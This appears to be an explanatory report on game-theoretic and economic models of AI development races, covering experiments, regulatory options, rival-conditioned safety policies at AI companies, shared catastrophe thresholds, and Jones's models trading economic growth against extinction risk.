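The three levels, 10, 60 and 90 percent, happen to fall in different zones. The game's welfare threshold is about 13 percent, and the risk-dominance calculation applied to its payoffs gives an upper boundary of about 66 percent. The simple model predicts that people would choose the unsafe option at 10 and 60 percent and the safe one at 90 percent.

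| Maximum risk | Zone | Prediction | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Innovation | Unsafe | 64% |
| 60% | Dilemma | Unsafe | 56% |
| 90% | Compliance | Safe | 56% |

The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that people would take fewer risks at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. They had also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe moves in the race, but it didn't. This indifference to risk greatly reduced expected payoffs at the 90 percent level, where two players who were always unsafe could expect 6.8 points each and two who were always safe could expect 59.

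The researchers added the 10 percent risk level after seeing the first results. The gap between 64 and 56 percent is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the main regressions, which follow 338 participants through 2,888 decisions. South Africans also made up 69 percent of the players at the 10 percent level and 23 percent of those at the 60 percent level, so the lower risk may not explain the whole gap.

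Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their hypotheses, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to follow their rivals. In one of the main regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one, which would turn an even chance into about 70 percent. In the analysis they had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more careless overall than others, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were careless throughout.

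The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just made safe moves, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This association was barely significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another, and it disappeared for players who had just made an unsafe move. The researchers warn that none of these associations shows what caused a player's choice.

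The experiment doesn't refute the model outright, because imitation needs time to spread a strategy and each participant played only one race, for a prize worth £2. Fernández Domingos and Han could roughly reproduce the behaviour with a version of the imitation model, but only by lowering β to 0.01. At that value, a player copies a rival who earns 50 points more only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a rival who earns the same. People so insensitive to payoffs won't switch from unsafe to safe at a particular level of risk.

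These results don't change the welfare threshold, which is based on comparing payoffs rather than predicting behaviour. They do undermine the upper boundary. A regulator who expected very high risks to make developers careful would have been wrong about these players, who skipped precautions more than half the time when the maximum risk was 90 percent.

The experiment's rules also let a player make one unsafe move at the start, gain half a step and play safe from then on, which the comparison of always-safe and always-unsafe teams leaves out. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this tactic carries a 10 percent chance of a setback and wins the whole prize from an always-safe rival. Fernández Domingos and Han find that always playing safe is therefore never stable in their game. At the 90 percent level, the stable strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival's last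 move, so players stay safe only because their rivals retaliate against unsafe moves.

### Regulating only the dilemma zone

Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should intervene only where private and collective interests conflict. In short races, that means enforcing precautions in the dilemma zone and leaving the other two zones alone. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) warns that badly timed rules can stifle beneficial innovation. Intervening selectively requires regulators to know which zone a race is in, but early in a technology's life there is little data to determine this.

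A blanket penalty on unsafe development can do harm. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a sanction that slows unsafe teams down. With an unsafe speed of 1.5 and a sanction of 1, an unsafe team's speed drops to 0.5, half that of a safe team. The unsafe team then loses the race however small the disaster risk is, so teams become safe even in the innovation zone. A sanction of 0.5 does less harm in that zone but leaves more unsafe development in the dilemma zone.

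A fine could, in theory, avoid this problem. When an unsafe team beats a safe one, it takes the half of the prize that its rival would otherwise have won. In the short-race example, a fine equal to the rival's loss, about 50 per round, would lower the disaster risk above which teams choose safety from 78 percent to 33 percent. Teams in the innovation zone would pay the fine and remain unsafe, so the regulator would not need to know the disaster risk. But it would need to know the size of the prize and catch every offender. If a disaster leaves a team unable to pay, the fine on the survivors has to rise to about 75.

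Rewards for safe teams have the same effect on the choice but cost much more. Paying two safe teams 50 per round for 100 rounds takes 10,000, as much as the prize. A more promising reward is to help safe teams work faster, for example by giving them free access to testing facilities. Raising their speed from 1 to 1.2 would lower the welfare threshold to 20 percent but the upper boundary only from 78 to 73 percent, so the dilemma zone would get slightly wider. Such help removes the temptation to skip precautions only if it makes safe teams as fast as unsafe ones.

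Another possibility is to withhold the prize until a team proves its product is safe. Han, Lenaerts and their co-authors point out that vaccine developers already need approval before they can sell, whereas AI developers can usually release their products without it.

### Voluntary commitments

The same paper proposes a way to protect safe teams without penalising everyone else. Before a race, two teams can agree to take precautions, and either can then face a sanction for breaking the agreement. If one refuses to agree, both can skip precautions without penalty.

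In the simulations, this arrangement gives the desired result in all three zones. When the disaster risk is low, teams mostly develop unsafely and refuse to sign. At intermediate risks, they sign, keep their word and punish those who don't. At high risks, they develop safely without any agreement.

The agreement works because a team that is willing to sign does not stay safe against one that refuses, so the refuser can't easily take the prize from it. Both teams are then unsafe and each earns 76.5 per round, before accounting for any disaster. Two teams that sign earn 51 each. Signing is therefore the better choice when 51 is more than (1 − p) × 76.5, which is also when safety gives more welfare. If signing reduces payoffs only slightly and the teams keep their promises, private and collective interests coincide.

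The agreement is vulnerable to a team that signs and then cheats. At a disaster risk of 50 percent, that team would earn 75.6 against an honest partner instead of 51. The simulated sanction stops most cheats when the punishing team gives up only 0.3 of its own speed to take 1 from the offender. Some cheats survive when the punishing team loses as much speed as the offender. One proposed alternative, damaging the offender's public reputation, would take less from the punishing team.

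The proposal also covers only pairs of teams. In a larger race, a single refusal could free everyone else from the agreement, or leave the teams that signed exposed to the one that stayed out. The proposal also treats an honest refusal as harmless, which is reasonable only if a disaster would harm no one but the team that refused.

### Unequal teams

So far every team has been equally likely to race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* instead places teams in networks where each races only its neighbours. On a regular grid, where each team has four or eight neighbours, the results hardly change. In networks where a few teams have many connections and most have few, unsafe development becomes much less common in both short and long races, across almost the whole range of risks and speeds.

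In such a network, a well-connected team takes part in many races, and many others can copy it. The paper suggests that regulators could concentrate on a small number of influential participants and rely on other teams to copy them. This might suit an industry with a few large firms and many small ones. It is less helpful for a race between a handful of leading AI companies that all compete with one another, because they all have the same connections and the full dilemma returns. A rule for the influential participants could also backfire if following it lost them business, since other teams copy those that succeed.

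### When a rival skips precautions

Leading AI companies have published safety policies that take account of what their rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025). OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI may have revised the clause since then.

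Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

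The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, 2026 lists measures that the company expects to carry out whatever others do, along with stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the stricter recommendations unilaterally, but it has made commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In April, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy updates page that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first.

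OpenAI's clause resembles the conditionally safe strategy, except that the company promises to stay more careful than the rival it is responding to. Anthropic's stricter tier is closer to the voluntary agreement, since it takes effect only if others join. Neither company goes as far as the simulated teams, which drop every precaution once a rival does.

Such conditions can support safety if they show rivals that skipping precautions will not give them a lasting lead. But for this to work, a company has to see what its rivals are doing. It can observe a public release, but not a review that a rival skipped months earlier or a model that the rival uses only internally. A company that wrongly believes a rival has relaxed its safeguards may relax its own, and the rival may then do the same. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts before relaxing its safeguards offers some protection against this.

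In the model, society also gains little when a second team skips precautions too, because the prize arrives no sooner and the two teams only divide it differently. At a disaster risk of 50 percent, an unsafe team racing a safe one earns 75.6 per round and its rival earns 1.8, for a total of 77.4. If the rival also drops its precautions, its own earnings rise to 38.25, but the total falls to 76.5.

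Anthropic gives a different reason for keeping up. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This could justify staying in the race if that research also made rivals' systems safer. The race model can't test this argument because, in the model, a team's precautions protect only that team.

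## When the disaster harms people outside the race

In the race model, a disaster is a private setback that harms only the team that skipped the precautions, as when a company has to withdraw a faulty product. A shared catastrophe also harms rivals or people outside the race, as when a company's system shuts down a country's hospitals.

Han and colleagues add shared harm in an appendix and find that their welfare threshold does not change. This is because their comparison does not count everyone's losses. Counting them all can lower the acceptable disaster risk from 33 percent to a small fraction of that.

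### Why the original threshold does not move

In the appendix, an unsafe team's disaster also takes a fraction f of its safe rival's payoff, from nothing at f = 0 to everything at f = 1. In the short-race example, a safe team racing an unsafe one earns 1.8 per round when f = 0. With a disaster risk of 50 percent and f = 1, its expected payoff falls to 0.9.

The number f matters only when a safe team races against an unsafe one. The welfare comparison is between two safe teams, which cause no disasters, and two unsafe ones, so the short-race threshold is 1 − 1/s for every value of f.

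Two unsafe teams should suffer most from shared harm, since each faces its rival's disaster as well as its own. But the appendix multiplies an unsafe team's payoff by 1 − p only once, as if a rival's disaster could not affect it. This is correct only if both teams always fail together, for instance because they rely on the same flawed method. The calculation also leaves out people outside the race.

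Sharing the harm hardly changes what teams choose in a short race, because a safe team that loses to an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose. The effect is larger in a long race, because safety no longer protects a team from its rival's disaster. When the probability of discovery is 0.3 per round and setbacks are private, teams choose safety at disaster risks above 34 percent. With f = 1, that boundary rises to 54 percent, past the welfare threshold of 45 percent. For conditionally safe teams it rises exactly to the welfare threshold, and Han and colleagues conclude that shared risk improves welfare and reduces the need for regulation. That conclusion holds only if the welfare threshold stays at 45 percent when the harm is shared.

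In the experiment with volunteers, a disaster harmed only the player who caused it, so the results cannot establish how people respond to shared harm. Fernández Domingos and Han list this as one of the study's limitations.

### Several sources of disaster

Suppose each of two unsafe teams has an independent probability p of causing a disaster, and either disaster destroys both teams' payoffs. The teams keep their earnings only if neither has a disaster, which has a probability of (1 − p)². In a short race, safe development then gives the higher welfare when

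p > 1 − 1/√s

With a speed advantage of 1.5, the disaster risk above which two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones falls from 33 to 18 percent if either team's disaster can ruin both. At a risk of 25 percent, for example, two safe teams average 51 per round. Two unsafe teams average 57.4 if a disaster harms only the team that causes it, but 43 if it ruins both. Han and colleagues do not make this calculation, which applies their short-race payoffs to a different kind of disaster.

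With N teams, the threshold is 1 − 1/s^(1/N). The table again uses s = 1.5.

| Unsafe teams | Threshold for each team's disaster risk | Chance of at least one disaster at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 33% |
| 3 | 13% | 33% |
| 5 | 8% | 33% |
| 10 | 4% | 33% |

A one-in-three chance of disaster is still acceptable for the race as a whole, but that limit applies to all the teams' combined risk. A regulator who checks companies one at a time could easily miss that the combined risk is too high. If two companies race, a 10 percent risk each is within the limit, but with five such companies the chance of at least one disaster is 41 percent.

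This result assumes that each team can cause a disaster independently of the others. If all the teams copy the same flawed technique and fail together, or if only the first finished system can do harm, adding teams does not add sources of disaster, and the threshold stays at 33 percent. Real developers are probably somewhere in between, since they share published methods but train and test their systems separately.

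Shared harm also widens the dilemma zone, the range of risks in which teams choose the worse course. The disaster risk above which two teams choose safety falls from 78 to 71 percent, because racing an unsafe rival becomes less rewarding. But the welfare threshold falls further, from 33 to 18 percent, so the zone now runs from 18 to 71 percent.

### Losses outside the race

To include outsiders, let V be the value of safe development, and let D be the loss that a disaster imposes on people outside the race. Unsafe development is worth sV if it succeeds. If p is now the chance that the whole race ends in disaster, the two courses give equal welfare when V = (1 − p)sV − pD. Safe development is better when

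p > (s − 1)V / (sV + D)

The numerator is the gain from speed, and the denominator is everything a disaster would take away, including the faster success. This formula also extends the race model and does not appear in the 2020 paper.

The first column of results below keeps the race model's per-round scoring, with s set to 1.5. The other two columns use totals discounted at 3 percent a year, so the value of finishing earlier replaces s. That value is 1.22 for a 20-year race and 1.015 for an 18-month race.

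| Loss to outsiders | Per-round scoring | 20-year race, discounted | 18-month race, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 18% | 1.5% |
| D = V | 20% | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| D = 10V | 4.3% | 1.9% | 0.14% |
| D = 100V | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.015% |

These figures apply to the whole race. If five teams could each independently cause a disaster and D is 10V, the 4.3 percent in the first column allows each team less than a 1 percent chance of doing so.

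An outside loss of a hundred times V is conceivable. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a value of life that implies people would each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. That is more than a year of economic output per person, so a disaster that killed everyone would be equivalent to each person losing more than a century of output. The bottom row would then describe a technology whose safe development is worth a little over a year of output per person.

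Counting outsiders can also raise the threshold, because they benefit when the technology succeeds. In the race model, V includes only the developers' earnings. Suppose customers and the public gain nine times as much as the developers, and gain it sooner if development is faster. The total benefit of safe development is then 10V, which equals an outside loss of 10V, and the threshold is 20 percent. Counting the outsiders' losses but not their gains would put the threshold at 4.3 percent and make speed look worse than it is.

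Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this much further. He compares developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and concludes that people alive today should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. Whether he is right depends on how one values longer lives and extinction. Even someone who rejects his conclusion has to include the public's gains in the formula along with its losses. The people who would bear most of D may also get little of the benefit, which the total doesn't show.

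### Races that the danger does not stop

Economists and philosophers have built several models of whether developers would become careful on their own once a disaster could destroy them all, and the results conflict.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the earliest of these models in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

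In this model, the only benefit of finishing earlier is beating the other teams. A social planner would therefore require full safety from every team, which would eliminate the risk of disaster, and the most capable team would still win.

The teams choose a different safety level. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level, because the enmity e matters only if the system works. The loss is the extra danger in the cases the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n for n teams. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1.

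With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one-half, so the race has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60 percent for five.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that giving teams more information makes disaster more likely. When two teams at full enmity know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions.

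In *Racing to the Precipice*, the fear of disaster still restrains the teams somewhat. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not restrain them at all. In his model, two countries decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins V if the system works. If it fails, both countries lose D. In the simplest case, the country that waits gets nothing from a success but suffers just as much from a failure. Deploying first is better than coming second when

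(1 − p)V − pD − I > −pD

The expected loss pD is on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. A country therefore prefers to deploy first whenever p is below 1 − I/V, however bad the disaster would be. A planner who counts both countries' losses would deploy only when p is below (V − I)/(V + 2D).

Suppose the prize is 100, the cost of deployment 20 and the loss to each country 1,000. Each country will deploy at any disaster risk below 80 percent, while the planner's limit is 3.8 percent. Doubling the loss lowers the planner's limit to 2 percent but leaves the countries' limit at 80 percent. With the original loss, a country that deploys at a risk between 7.3 and 80 percent expects to be worse off than if nobody had deployed, but it deploys anyway because it expects to do even worse by coming second. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the loss grows.

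A larger loss can even speed up the race if each country thinks it is the more careful one. A country that puts its own disaster risk at 15 percent and its rival's at 20 percent thinks that deploying first reduces its expected loss by 50. Anthropic's argument that careful developers should stay at the frontier is similar. It is sound for a developer that really is safer and cannot stop the others, but two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them will be wrong.

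Tan proposes changing the payoffs by making the deploying country liable or by sharing the prize. The liability would have to be 2D. He acknowledges that no company or government could post that much as collateral, although a smaller amount would still help. In the example, with a disaster risk of 20 percent, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent of the prize for sharing alone to make the countries choose as the planner would.

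*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When an industry's resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. By the companies' own valuation, it would then be better if nobody built AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school, that a company suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

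The critical number also affects policy. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few companies it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on precautions. Restricting access to computing power could therefore backfire in such a market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, unlike Tan, also find that when one company credibly commits to caution, its competitors can slow down too, and all of them may be better off.

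### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* whether countries might agree out of self-interest to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, each of two countries chooses either to pause, which is completely safe, or to race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, and each country loses C in a catastrophe, where C can be much greater than 1.

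A simplified version shows how the result depends on C. In this version, the countries are equally capable, a country that races always beats one that pauses, the loser gets nothing, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. Each entry is one country's expected payoff.

| Own choice and rival's choice | C = 1 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, rival pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race, rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.10 |
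| Pause, rival races | −0.15 | −0.75 |
| Race, rival races | 0.28 | −0.33 |

If the harm from a catastrophe only equals the value of winning, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the harm is five times that value, a country does best by matching its rival, so once both are pausing or both are racing, neither has a reason to switch on its own. The threshold between these cases is C = 2.3, where C is the harm from a catastrophe divided by the value of winning. It falls to 1.3 if the loser of a safe race also gets 30 percent of the value of winning.

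A planner who counted both countries' payoffs would always choose the mutual pause, because an earlier finish has no value in the model. For the two countries together, the pause is worth 1, and racing is worth 0.55 if C is 1 or −0.65 if C is 5.

The bottom two rows reproduce Tan's result. Against a rival that is already racing, a country gains 0.43 by joining, whatever the value of C, because the 15 percent risk exists either way. If each racing country is instead an independent source of catastrophe, joining raises the total risk from 15 to 28 percent, and a country prefers to pause even against a racing rival if C is above about 2.8. So the assumption of independent risks, which lowers the welfare threshold when there are several teams, also gives each team a selfish reason to stay out.

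In their full model, Roussel and colleagues allow for one country being ahead and for uncertainty about the technology. Racing is most tempting when the countries are nearly level. If one country is clearly ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive, because neither country can count on winning by racing.

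They also argue that a moratorium is becoming more realistic because people increasingly think a loss of control would be very harmful. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures and a poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. This is weak support because neither the letter nor the poll measures how governments weigh the danger against military and economic advantage. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and campaigns for a moratorium.

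In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies continually adjust their speed in response to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, g, expressed as a fraction of the companies' maximum speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading company's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. It would end both companies' profits for good, and its hazard rate depends only on the leading company.

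If two level companies advance together at full speed, their profits grow at a certain rate, here called k. If they keep pace with safety instead, profits grow at only g times k. Pacing gives them the higher joint value when

hazard rate > (1 − g) × k

The right-hand side is the profit growth the companies give up by going slower. If profits would grow by 4 percent a year at full speed and safety advances half as fast, the threshold is a hazard of 2 percent a year, or about an 18 percent chance of disaster over a decade. If future profits are also discounted at 5 percent a year and the hazard is constant once the companies pass the safety level, pacing is worth about 33 times current annual profit. Racing is worth 50 times current annual profit at a hazard of 1 percent a year, but 17 times at 5 percent.

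When the hazard is low, the companies always race. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can persist, so the companies could get stuck in a race even though pacing would leave them at least as well off. When the hazard is high, pacing is an equilibrium and having both companies race at all times no longer is.

Pacing can last because when one company slows down, its rival takes the lead, and the danger then depends only on the rival's speed. If the hazard is high enough, the rival prefers to stop and wait for safety to catch up. Faster progress in safety makes this restraint easier to sustain, but companies may still race even if safety research almost keeps up with full-speed development. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide new capabilities until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

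### How large the gap could be

Most of these models show the direction of the gap between racing and restraint but don't realistically estimate its size. Gan tries to estimate it for companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys the earnings of all, and the benchmark is again the rule that would serve the companies best if they all followed it.

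| Situation | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, with no reward for arriving first | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Under the common rule, the chance of catastrophe is 5.8 percent. The 4.1 percent figure applies only if the companies also raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5 to 25 percent. At 5.8 percent, the common rule's discounted value in the earlier example is about 79 instead of 81.

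Gan divides the reasons for racing into three. Under the common rule, only discounting applies, and the companies accept a month's delay for a cut of 0.25 percentage points in the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazard rates. A company choosing alone wants a further 0.5 points because it counts only a third of the danger it adds, and another 7.5 points because a delay would help its rivals win. In total, it accepts the delay only for a cut of about 8.3 points, 33 times the cut needed under the common rule.

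Rivalry dominates partly because of how Gan chose these numbers. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the three companies would use half their computing power for research, as in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from the same scenario. If that chance is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and rivalry explains less than half of the difference, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes.

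One company that slows down alone achieves far less than a common rule. If it adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 57 percent. A race also weakens the effect of extra spending on safety. If every company raises its safety share to 25 percent but can still choose its speed, they race harder and the chance of catastrophe is still 54 percent. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

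### Why the models disagree about restraint

The models differ mainly in what happens when one developer waits. Tan assumes that the rival deploys at once and at the same disaster risk, so the developer that waits gives up the prize without reducing the risk. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the rival notices and reconsiders. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, waiting removes the danger if the other country waits too, so a large enough loss can sustain a pause.

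Each assumption fits a different stage of a race. While capabilities are still growing gradually, developers have time to observe one another and respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the last weeks before a decisive deployment, a rival may be unable or unwilling to wait, and Tan's calculation becomes more plausible. Tan expects reliable monitoring to let a leader slow down while its rival is far behind, but he thinks it could provoke a rush near the end, when the trailing country realises it is about to lose. He also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which countries choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first.

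The winner's share of the prize matters just as much. Tan's suicide region disappears if the two countries share the prize equally. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that don't mind who wins take full precautions. In Gan's model, halving the importance of a head start lengthens the race from 18 to 29 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Racing is therefore inevitable only if a rival will carry on regardless and coming second is nearly worthless.

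Even if developers slow the race on their own, it may still be too fast for everyone else. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits, Gan's common rule counts only the companies' earnings, and Tan's planner counts only two countries. If outsiders would lose ten times as much as the developers stand to gain, and would share little of the benefit, the acceptable risk of disaster is far below the level at which any of these developers would choose to wait.

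## Weighing growth and longer lives against extinction

If a disaster could kill everyone, a planner has to compare extra income with lost lives. If the planner adds both up in dollars, an extra $1,000 counts the same however rich people have become. But AI could make people many times richer, and *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) showed that the acceptable risk of extinction depends heavily on how much they would still gain from more money. A journal published a revised version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

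### The value of a year of life

American policymakers typically value a life at about $10 million. A 40-year-old has perhaps 40 years left, so each year is worth about $250,000. Jones puts average consumption at $40,000 a year, which makes a year of life worth about six years of consumption.

A year can be worth more than a person spends in it because the first few thousand dollars buy food and shelter, while the last few buy things people could do without. Jones defines the value of a year of life, v, as

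v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here c is a person's yearly consumption and u(c) is the utility, or well-being, they get from a year at that level, with death counted as zero. The extra utility from one more dollar is u′(c), so the denominator values the whole year's consumption as if every dollar added as little utility as the final one.

Utility also depends on risk aversion, γ. The next table sets average American consumption today to 1 and its utility to 6.

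| γ | Utility of consuming c | Added by doubling today's consumption | Most that any amount of consumption could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 0.69 | No limit |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 0.375 | 0.5 |

At γ = 2, unlimited riches raise utility from 6 to 7, so a person who otherwise expected to stay at today's consumption would accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of death to get them.

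### How long to keep using AI

In Jones's first model, a planner decides how many years to use an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g and carries a probability h of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that, if people survive, they live at the higher level of consumption forever.

One more year of AI gains each person g times a year's consumption, and costs a probability h of losing a life worth v times a year's consumption. The planner should continue as long as h × v is less than g, and stop when

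v(c) = g/h

Population size and the discount rate cancel out because the gain and the loss both apply to everyone and to every future year.

Suppose AI brings 10 percent annual growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. The planner then uses it until the value of a year of life, v, rises from 6 years of consumption to 10. At γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57 percent richer, after four and a half years.

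| γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the planner should not use AI at all. The expected loss from a year of use would be 2 percent of 6 years' consumption, or 12 percent of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10 percent gain. This conclusion holds for every γ, because γ affects only how fast v rises as people grow richer. The break-even yearly risk is 10 percent divided by 6, or about 1.7 percent.

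Jones calls the two risk rates "completely made up", and the value of 6 for v is uncertain too. In later work, he puts average consumption at $56,000, which lowers v to about 4.5. At a 2 percent yearly risk, a planner with γ = 1 would then use AI for about five years and accept a total risk of 10 percent.

The first model also assumes that the economy stops growing when the planner turns AI off. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, instead assumes that the economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI. With 10 percent growth under AI, a 1 percent yearly risk and γ = 1.01, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk falls from 31 to 14 percent. At γ = 2, the planner would no longer use AI unless the discount rate were above 7 percent a year.

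### The cut-off for a one-time risk

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth from the start. The planner decides once whether to adopt AI permanently. Adoption carries a one-time probability p of killing everyone, and if people survive, consumption grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent. Writing U for the discounted sum of everyone's future utility, the planner should adopt AI if

(1 − p) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

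The highest acceptable risk is therefore

p = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

Jones also considers an AI that brings infinite consumption immediately, and one that halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The working paper reports these cut-offs:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
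|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The 7.1 percent figure is easy to check by hand. Jones discounts future utility by 2 percent a year, one point for deaths and one for impatience after allowing for births. At γ = 2, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c, so it falls short of its maximum of 7 by 1/c. A utility of 7 every year, discounted at 2 percent, is worth 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI, the shortfall shrinks by 2 percent a year through economic growth and another 2 percent through discounting, so it totals 1/0.04, or 25, which is 7.1 percent of 350.

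Life without AI is therefore worth 325. Infinite consumption removes the shortfall and raises the value to 350. The cut-off is 1 − 325/350 = 1/14, or 7.1 percent.

With 10 percent growth, the shortfall is 1/0.12, or about 8, and life is worth about 342. This growth already provides two-thirds of what infinite consumption could add, so making growth infinite raises the cut-off only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent.

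If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a γ above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares several futures in which AI takes over important decisions. It also finds that a planner would accept substantial extinction risk for growth only if utility has no upper limit. Even then, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

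The true value of γ may lie between the rows of the table. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts people's measured γ at around 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula gives a cut-off of about 10 percent for fast growth and 17 percent for infinite consumption.

The upper limit on utility could also rise. Houlden cites Trammell's argument that a person with infinite wealth can live better today than they could have a thousand years ago, because they can buy medicines and devices that did not exist then. If new products made possible by AI raised the limit from 7 to 8, the cut-off for infinite consumption at γ = 2 would rise from 7.1 to 19 percent.

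### Why longer lives count for so much

Extra consumption adds less utility as people grow richer, but an extra year of life adds a full year of utility. If AI halves the death rate, the discount rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent. At γ = 2, life with AI and 10 percent growth is then worth 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or about 458, and the cut-off is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent.

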